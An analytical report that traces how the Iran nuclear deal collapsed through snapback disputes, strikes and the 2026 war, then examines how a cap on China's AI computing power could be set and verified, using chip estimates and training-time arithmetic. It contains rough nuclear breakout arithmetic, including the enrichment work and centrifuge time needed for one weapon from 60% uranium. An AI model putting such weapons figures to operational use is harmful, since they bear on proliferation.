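The E3 started the complaints procedure on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran dropped the cap on centrifuges. Iran Watch's diagram *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants extended the discussion on 23 January and again, indefinitely, on 4 February. The E3 did not want the dispute to reach the Security Council, because snapback would have ended a deal they were trying to save, they could use it only once, and Iran had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they used it.

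The UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020. In August the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend it, with only two members voting in favor. On 20 August Secretary of State Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's breaches and claimed to have started snapback, two years after the United States left the deal.

His lawyers defended this in a document that the United Nations (2020) published, pointing out that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name as a participant. They argued that leaving the deal affected only a "non-binding political arrangement" and could not change the resolution. The State Department had told Congress in 2015 that the deal was only political, which made it easier to leave. The administration now used the same point to claim a right under the deal it had left.

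The argument had some support in the text, because the resolution has no rule for what happens when a participant withdraws. But Trump had announced in 2018 that he was ending American participation, and it's hard to see why his government should then keep participants' most powerful right. Russia cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice that a country can't keep the rights that go with obligations it has disowned.

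Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the American claim. The Council's president decided he could take no further action without agreement, so the vote never took place. The United States declared the UN sanctions restored on 19 September, and almost every other government ignored the declaration. President Biden withdrew the claim in February 2021. The negotiators had designed snapback so that no veto could block it, but it still depended on other governments accepting that the procedure had begun.

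### The European snapback of 2025

The E3 waited until the power had almost expired. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, readmitted inspectors to the sites bombed that June and accounted for its enriched uranium. They did not think Iran had met these conditions, and on 28 August all three notified the Council in a letter cited in a draft resolution reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. The 30 days would therefore run out before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

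On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, so the resolution failed without a veto. China and Russia then proposed extending Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to leave time for diplomacy. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) summarises their text, which welcomed a new agreement on inspections between Iran and the IAEA. That proposal also failed, with four votes in favour, on 26 September. The UN sanctions returned at the end of the following day, and the EU restored its own two days later.

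Iran, Russia and China called the snapback void. They argued that the E3 could not punish Iran for breaking its promises when they had not kept their own, and that the E3 had skipped the dispute procedure. A legal paper that the United Nations (2025) circulated among member states sets out the second argument at length, under a heading about the "need to exhaust the procedure". The E3 had made nearly the same procedural complaint about Iran in 2020.

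The E3 had the stronger case on procedure. The resolution only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own process first, and its binding paragraphs require only a notification. The deal itself does call for a description of the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust that process, but the E3 could cite their January 2020 complaint and years of talks. Iran's side could fairly reply that the participants had suspended that complaint without completing the process.

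The argument about broken promises is harder to dismiss, because European companies had left Iran and the E3 had failed to replace what the country had lost. But the E3 had tried to maintain sanctions relief and had never left the deal, so they were in a much better position than the United States had been in 2020.

The E3 treated the old UN sanctions as binding from 28 September. Iran, Russia and China held that the resolution had expired on schedule on 18 October, leaving no UN sanctions in force. Diario de Pernambuco notes that Iran also declared in October that the deal itself was over. By then both sides agreed that the deal had ended, but they still disagreed about whether Russia could legally sell Iran weapons.

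The restored UN sanctions did limited economic damage. The rial fell to a record low, but the old UN resolutions had never banned Iranian oil, and American sanctions had already driven out most large companies. China, which bought most of the oil, did not recognise the snapback. The European threat to trigger it was weaker because the United States had already applied most of the available economic pressure after withdrawing from the deal in 2018.

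### The strikes of June 2025

The deal's text does not cover what would happen if a country bombed Iran's nuclear plants, though the one-year breakout target was partly meant to leave time for military action.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, for the first time in almost 20 years. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days.

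Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun work on turning it into weapons. The first claim was about right, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

According to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except the new one at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows. That July, the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years.

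The strikes also ended most of the remaining inspections. Iran suspended access to the bombed sites, which violated its safeguards agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. By Holdren's figures, that is enough for about 11 bombs if enriched further.

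With so much 60% uranium, Iran could finish enriching enough for one bomb in a small hidden workshop. The remaining work is 130 SWU, which 200 of Iran's newest centrifuges could do in about 40 days, at a cautious estimate of 6 SWU a year each. The strikes greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich large amounts of uranium, but Iran would not need a plant the size of Natanz for this work, and inspectors had lost most of their means of finding a small one.

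### The war of 2026 and two weeks of oil relief

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The strikes again hit nuclear facilities and this time led to a much longer war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed, and the price of crude reached $125 a barrel in late April. Closing the strait gave Iran a way to harm the United States that it had lacked in 2018 and that did not involve centrifuges.

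A ceasefire in April led to the June memorandum, under which Iran would let ships through the strait and the United States would let Iran sell oil while the two sides negotiated. Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026) reports that the US Treasury issued a licence on 22 June covering the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil. *OFAC Rescinds Iranian Sanctions Relaxation Following Renewed Conflict* (2026), a law firm analysis in the National Law Review, dates the licence to 21 June and adds that it was to last until 21 August.

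The waiver lasted until 7 July. An AFP report in Gulf Times, *US revokes Iran oil waiver* (2026), linked the revocation to attacks on three tankers in the strait. A narrower licence barred new sales and gave companies until 17 July to complete those already in progress, with the proceeds paid into a blocked account. American forces also struck targets inside Iran on 7 July.

The U.S. revoked a waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacked tankers. An American official told CBS News that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" (*U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, called the revocation a breach of the memorandum.

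This was nearly the opposite of the 2015 procedure, because the United States accused Iran, judged the case and imposed the penalty itself, without a commission or a waiting period. That made the threat of losing the relief very credible, but it also made the relief worth little, because few traders could have bought, shipped and sold a cargo of oil in about two weeks.

The memorandum was also easier to break, because it tied the oil licence to a ceasefire and a shipping lane as well as to nuclear talks. The 2015 deal did not cover regional conflicts, so a clash at sea would not automatically have ended Iran's oil sales or given it a reason to keep inspectors out.

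### The position in early December 2026

Fighting has continued on a smaller scale since the June memorandum, which the Arms Control Association describes as having ended the war. The United States is blockading Iranian ports, and on 17 November its aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, an official told JNS (*IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). Bahrain and Kuwait reported attacks from the air the next day. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said two oil tankers struck mines in the strait on 29 November.

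Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. Their visit to the Bushehr power station on 12–15 September was the only inspection mentioned in the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November. According to an earlier IAEA report, described in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency could not establish the current size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stockpile. Grossi believed in March that much of the 60% uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. In November the IAEA reported regular traffic at the entrance to those tunnels, but vehicles could be there for many reasons.

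The new plant at Isfahan worries the agency most. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, Diario de Pernambuco reports. Iran may have installed a few hundred centrifuges there, or none.

Iran has named several conditions for letting inspectors back. It told the IAEA that the American military threat must end first. On 29 November the head of its atomic agency, Mohammad Eslami, insisted that the IAEA condemn the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). According to the same report, Tehran says it will discuss access to the damaged sites only as part of a final agreement and after practical steps towards lifting sanctions. Iran has a real security concern, because inspectors' findings could help an attacker choose the next targets. But its duty to account for its nuclear material comes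 from its safeguards agreement, which never depended on the 2015 deal or on sanctions relief.

The dispute may be moving back to the Security Council. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, on the website Savage Minds, reports that the IAEA's board voted in September to refer Iran there, over Chinese and Russian objections. That claim needs better confirmation. If it is right, the board has done what it did in February 2006, but Russia and China can now veto any new sanctions.

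American policy has been unclear. On 12 November Trump wrote that he did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the memorandum, to concentrate on crime and corruption at home. The Arms Control Association thought Trump was unlikely to escalate, because Republicans and Democrats would probably resist it. Ten days after writing that he did not need a deal, Trump told a Fox News reporter, quoted in JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026), that he was "inclined" to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no agreement. On 1 December a Qatari official still hoped to revive the talks, according to The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

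### What ended the deal

Defenders of the deal usually answer that Trump ended it on 8 May 2018, and they have good evidence. The United States left only 23% of the way through the ten-year cap on centrifuges. Iran then stayed within its limits for nearly 14 months, including eight months after the oil sanctions returned in full. A government looking for an excuse to expand enrichment would hardly have waited so long. Iran would probably have kept the main limits considerably longer if sanctions relief had continued.

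The deal survived the US withdrawal in 2018, however. The other five powers stayed in it, the inspectors kept working, and the UN sanctions remained lifted for another seven years. As late as August 2022, the parties had a draft that would have brought the United States back. The withdrawal ended the exchange of limits for relief but left a framework in which the parties could have restored it.

Iran's choices did much to ensure that they never did. It could have stopped at the levels it had reached by January 2020, which were enough to show its anger and would have been quick to reverse. Instead it enriched uranium to 60%, gained experience with advanced centrifuges that no later agreement could take away, and let the inspectors lose track of its centrifuge rotors. It also asked for an end to the IAEA's inquiry into its old sites, though that inquiry was separate from the deal. The United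 States shares the blame for these years, since Biden kept Trump's sanctions in place while he negotiated, and the attacks inside Iran strengthened those who wanted to enrich more, but Iran could still have avoided going to 60%.

Opponents of the deal can argue that it was about to end anyway. Snapback came only three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, and the cap on centrifuges had less than four months left.

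This argument fails for the uranium itself. The limits of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kilograms on the stockpile were to last until January 2031. If Iran had still been observing them when the war began on 28 February 2026, its whole stockpile would have contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, too little for one bomb. Its 60% enriched uranium, which inspectors last estimated in June 2025, contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235.

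## Limiting Chinese computing power, and how it could be checked

The 2015 deal capped two things that inspectors could measure, Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. A cap on China's computing power would need equivalents. AI chips are a fair match for centrifuges, because both do a known amount of work in a year. Enriched uranium has no good match, and the closest is a trained AI model, which also stores the work that went into making it. But a model is a computer file that its owner can easily copy, so inspectors could never be sure they had seen every copy.

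Any cap would therefore have to apply to the chips or to how they are used. The most worrying use is training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Developers measure the scale of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

### Three things a cap could count

| Measure | What it would prevent | What it would leave free | How inspectors could count it |
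|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips China holds | A national build-up past a fixed size | Any use of the permitted chips, including one huge training run | Factory and import records, then visits |
| Chips in any one cluster | Fast training at a single site | Any number of smaller clusters | Visits, satellite images, power supply, cabling |
| FLOP in any one training run | New models above a chosen scale | Smaller runs, and running existing models for customers | Records of what the chips did, and a way to test those records |

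A limit on all chips would be the closest equivalent to Iran's cap of 5,060 centrifuges. Chips differ in speed, as centrifuges do, so the limit would need a common unit, and analysts mostly use the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and a chip that does half as many operations a second counts as half an H100. But this limit would restrict hospitals and online shops as much as AI laboratories, and the government could still use every permitted chip on one dangerous model.

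A cluster is a group of chips joined by fast cables so that they can work on one task. Big clusters are fairly easy to spot because they need large buildings, cooling and a lot of power, but several clusters can share a task. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to watch quite small data centres too.

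A limit on FLOP comes closest to addressing governments' worry about more powerful models. It is also the hardest to check, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. FLOP is also only a proxy for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors can verify such a limit, someone still has to show that it addresses the risk.

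Negotiators could combine these measures, as the 2015 deal combined limits on centrifuges and uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this in a draft treaty that would bind both the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip limit helps enforce the training limit.

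The draft is meant to halt progress towards AI that outperforms people at everything, so its limits are very strict. According to *Compute & Hardware*, an online reference page, developers had trained more than 30 models at about ten times the banned scale by mid-2025. A China-only bargain would probably need much higher limits, because China would be giving up something its competitors kept.

### How many chips China has

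In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every route by which Chinese users get AI chips.

| Source | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
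| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A ChinaTalk colleague instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies need, and also got about 2.8 million. The two shared their results only afterwards, so the match is encouraging, though the colleague acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because so little information is public.

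Smuggled chips account for much of the uncertainty. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, but nobody knows what share of the smuggling they uncovered, and the estimate depends heavily on whether it was 10% or 80%.

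China's own production is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is almost as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count, but less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce that year. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* gives for all Chinese makers. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year.

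SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But a finished chip also needs fast memory, and Epoch AI considers a shortage of that memory the main limit on Huawei. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Together, these estimates suggest that an inspector counting Chinese chips should watch the memory factories first.

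These ranges matter because a cap on chips has to start from an agreed count. The low and high estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirteen very large clusters. Inspectors in Iran had a similar problem with centrifuge rotors, since Iran supplied the first inventory. China would have an extra reason to leave chips off its list, because an accurate list could help American prosecutors find the smugglers. A deal with China might need to include an amnesty for past purchases to get an accurate count.

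A cap on chips inside China would also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up over a third of the total. ChinaTalk doubts that developers could use these for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a distance. That reason is weak, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other and could all be in one building in Malaysia. But rented chips are easier for Washington to monitor, because it could require cloud companies to identify their customers, as ChinaTalk recommends, without China's permission.

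### A training run in 29 days

For a cap on training, breakout time would be the time from deciding to break the limit to having a finished model above it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their training runs. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. For 100,000 chips:

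10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips. Two rows use Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which estimates the size of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

| H100-equivalents working together | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 7,900 | 1 year |
| 44,500 | 65 days |
| 81,000 (Horinger in November 2026) | 36 days |
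| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 141,000 (Horinger as projected for early 2028) | 21 days |
| 2.8 million (all the chips in ChinaTalk's estimate) | about 1 day, in theory |

Under the Iran deal, inspectors might have had to wait 24 days to enter a suspicious site. The 100,000 chips would finish 83% of the run in that time, and could finish it twice during the deal's 65-day procedure for complaints.

The example is rough. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and if the chips reached only 20% of their rated speed, the run would take 58 days, plus any time lost to equipment failures. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so the run could be shorter if the developer trained that way. China could also build larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.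 A Chinese site as large as Colossus 2 would finish the run in about two and a half days.

These figures largely rule out capping total chips as a way to buy time. To guarantee a one-year breakout time, China would have to give up more than 99% of its computing power, which no government would consider. Limiting each cluster to fewer than 7,900 chips could in principle provide that year, but only if something also stopped the clusters from working together.

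The alternative is to monitor training while it happens. China would declare large runs in advance, and instruments would send data throughout on what its big clusters were doing, as the monitors on the pipes at Natanz did for enrichment. If the data stopped or looked wrong, inspectors would need access within days at most, and the parties would need to have agreed beforehand on what happened next. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what the chips were doing.

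Catching a violation afterwards would be much less useful than it was in Iran. Inspectors could find traces of uranium years later, and Iran could dilute uranium it had enriched in violation of the deal, but a training run leaves no such traces in the building. Copies of the finished model may already exist in several places, and its owner can't prove that it has deleted them all.

### Why a compute cap ages faster

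According to Holdren's figures, enriching the uranium for an efficient bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, however good the centrifuges are. A better bomb design can use somewhat less uranium, but physics sets a minimum. The 2015 negotiators could therefore calculate what a given cap would mean ten years later.

AI has no such constant. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better data that let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer who stays within a fixed cap can do after two years what would originally have taken nine times as much compute, and after three years, 27 times as much. After two years, the 100,000 chips in the illustration above would need only about three days to train a model as capable as one that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP.

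The rate is uncertain. *Compute & Hardware* cites Epoch AI research on language models, which found that efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The table converts those figures.

| Efficiency doubles every | Gain in one year | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |

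This range covers one way of measuring progress in one kind of model, so the real uncertainty is wider.

One answer is to lower the cap every year, but China would then have to accept limits that tightened. Iran's limits loosened over time, which helped its leaders defend them. Negotiators would also have to guess the rate in advance. If they cut the cap to a third each year, then after two years it could be nearly three times too strict or about three times too loose, judging by the ends of the range above. A panel of experts could adjust the cap instead, but then China would be agreeing to a limit without knowing what it would be.

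A fixed cap on chips could also become outdated. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about six times as high after two years, while China's stock of chips stayed fixed. Chinese developers could build more capable models than the cap's designers had intended, giving Washington good reason to lower the cap, and still fall further behind the Americans, giving Beijing good reason to raise it. Iran's cap did not become outdated in this way, because 5,060 centrifuges had the same enrichment capacity however many other countries built.

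A limit on training may also miss progress from other sources. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra computing at that stage, without a new training run. Scher and Thiergart foresaw that agreements might have to cover this use, along with further training of a model after the main run. A cap on total chips would cover all of these, which is the best argument for having one even though it can't provide a long breakout time.

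### What inspectors could check in practice

Checking would start with a register listing each chip and its location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden site may be hard to find. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could begin this immediately if the inspected country allowed it. In China, inspectors would also need access to SMIC's and Huawei's factories, much as inspectors in Iran monitored the workshops that made rotors.

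A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it signals and time the replies, which shows roughly how far away it is because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would identify itself with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so chips probably need better protection before governments can rely on this method.

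Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to know how they are used. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records every job and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At the speed assumed earlier, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 69 million chip-hours. That is about 8% of what a site with 100,000 chips can supply in a year, so inspectors would have to verify more than 92% of the site's chip-hours. The same run would take only 0.4% of the yearly chip-hours of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, so the accounts would have to be extremely accurate unless inspectors could rule out smaller sites working together.

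The records themselves need checking, and Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do it:

- Security features built into the chips could log their activity. This gives the most detail, but the inspectors have to trust whoever made the chip.
- Network taps, devices that both sides have examined, could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job.
- Sensors could measure power use, while a separate computer that both sides trust repeats samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

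Trust in the chip's maker is an especially difficult problem in China because, by ChinaTalk's figures, foreign companies designed about half of the computing power there and Chinese companies the rest. Beijing might suspect hidden functions in an American chip, and Washington would have little reason to trust the data a Huawei chip reported about itself. Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because engineers can add them to existing equipment, whether foreign or Chinese.

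Baker and colleagues also list three methods that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need little new technology and could start soonest. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. China would also have to let its engineers talk privately to foreigners, which Iran's scientists rarely did.

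None of the papers claims the technical methods were ready. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expected that determined governments could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research was done. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods needed years of research, but argued that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them.

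The three papers share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their estimates are also forecasts about equipment that nobody had tested against a government trying to cheat. Even if the five-year estimate is right, a deal signed in 2026 would have to rely on visits, cameras and interviews until about 2031.

A simpler proposal from Scher and Thiergart might shorten the wait. It would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data to update a model during training, while a model that is answering customers only has to send text. The groups could therefore still serve customers but could not combine efficiently for training. A single group would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the earlier speed. Inspectors could check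 the connections without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only small changes.

This scheme resembles the welded pipes in Iran's test cascades, which let engineers run the machines without collecting enriched uranium. China would still want to train models, so the deal would need a few declared sites with full connections, where inspectors could concentrate their monitoring. This seems the most practical of the schemes in these papers for a first agreement, though the slow connections would need testing against improvements in long-distance training.

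### Better monitoring can also mean better spying

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that progress in monitoring may make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a deal in which the United States and China would both declare training runs above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

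More powerful analysis makes this worse. A rival could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of brief reports, and could keep the data until it had better tools for studying them. The inspected country therefore holds information back. The other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the original fear of spying. Domestic opponents can then treat any remaining doubt as proof that the deal cannot be verified.

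His historical example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can confirm exactly what information leaves the building. He cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six small tasks, but admits that nobody has shown this would work across a whole system against a hostile state. He also wants both countries' engineers to test the methods together before their governments commit to firm positions. Seismologists spent two decades doing this for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests.

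The argument is persuasive about the direction of the problem but includes no figures for its size, which must depend on the kind of check. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing power partly from satellite images of the site, so an inspector who counted the chips there would reveal relatively little new information. Checking the code and data of a training run, however, could reveal a company's most valuable methods. A limit on FLOP is therefore more intrusive than limits on chips or connections, though it is also better targeted.

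A China-only cap would make the fear of spying harder to overcome. In Daley's example, each country gives up some secrets but learns about the other's plans. Under a China-only cap, China would give up secrets and learn nothing about American laboratories. Iran accepted similar terms, and Israel and the United States later bombed its enrichment plants. China's leaders will have noticed that, whether or not inspectors' information helped in choosing the targets.

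### No treaty underneath

Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty predated the 2015 deal and outlasted it, but no treaty limits how many chips China can own or how large a model it can train. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) found that international work on AI had so far produced descriptions of the risks and voluntary standards. The IAEA had been operating for almost 60 years when the Iran deal took effect. AI has no equivalent agency, so the parties would have to create an inspectorate, hire people both sides trusted, and agree on what counts as an AI chip or a single training run.

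The same study describes the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and relies on countries to report on themselves. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. An AI agreement would start from an even weaker position, because the convention at least established that the weapons were illegal.

The gap would matter most if the deal failed. Inspectors would lose their right to be in China on the day it ended, and China could then use its chips however it liked without breaking any other promise. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2006, but it could not order China to limit its computing power because China can veto its decisions. The United States would have to rely on whatever the deal itself let it withhold.

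## Paying for limits with chips

Chips would be the main thing the United States could withhold if China broke a deal. American policy on selling them to China has changed direction several times since 2025, but none of the changes required China to limit its computing power. As of late 2026, a trade of chips for limits is still hypothetical, because the two governments have not included it among the announced topics for their talks on AI.

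### American chip policy since 2025

The United States barred sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, the United States barred those too a year later, and Nvidia designed another, the H20, as Hindustan Times' *The chip war behind Nvidia's Jenson Huang scandal* recounts.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | US government stops sales of the H20 |
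| Summer 2025 | It allows them again for a 15% share of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department begins to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China; Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad |

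The United States asked for money both times it reopened chip sales to China. It charged 25% for the H200 through a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), an independent US laboratory also had to test the chips, buyers had to follow screening rules, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. None of these terms capped the chips China could own or the models it could train.

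Few H200s have reached China, mostly because Beijing has withheld import approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the stored chips equal about a fifth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in April.

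US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But prices suggest that Chinese companies want the chips. One of CNA's sources said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could import the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

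Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned a few days earlier in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying.

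The new rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need an American licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide, and linked data centres count as one. The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

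At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States has therefore imposed something close to a cap on the size of each cluster, but only on rented chips and without China's agreement.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export controls, and had asked Congress to change that by law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties are trying to add three export-control bills to the year-end defence bill, according to Világgazdaság's *Szex- és kémbotrány után újabb háború robbanhat ki* (2026).

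### What the AI talks cover

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the rest of the agenda in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep humans in command of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow AI development.

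The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump he wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

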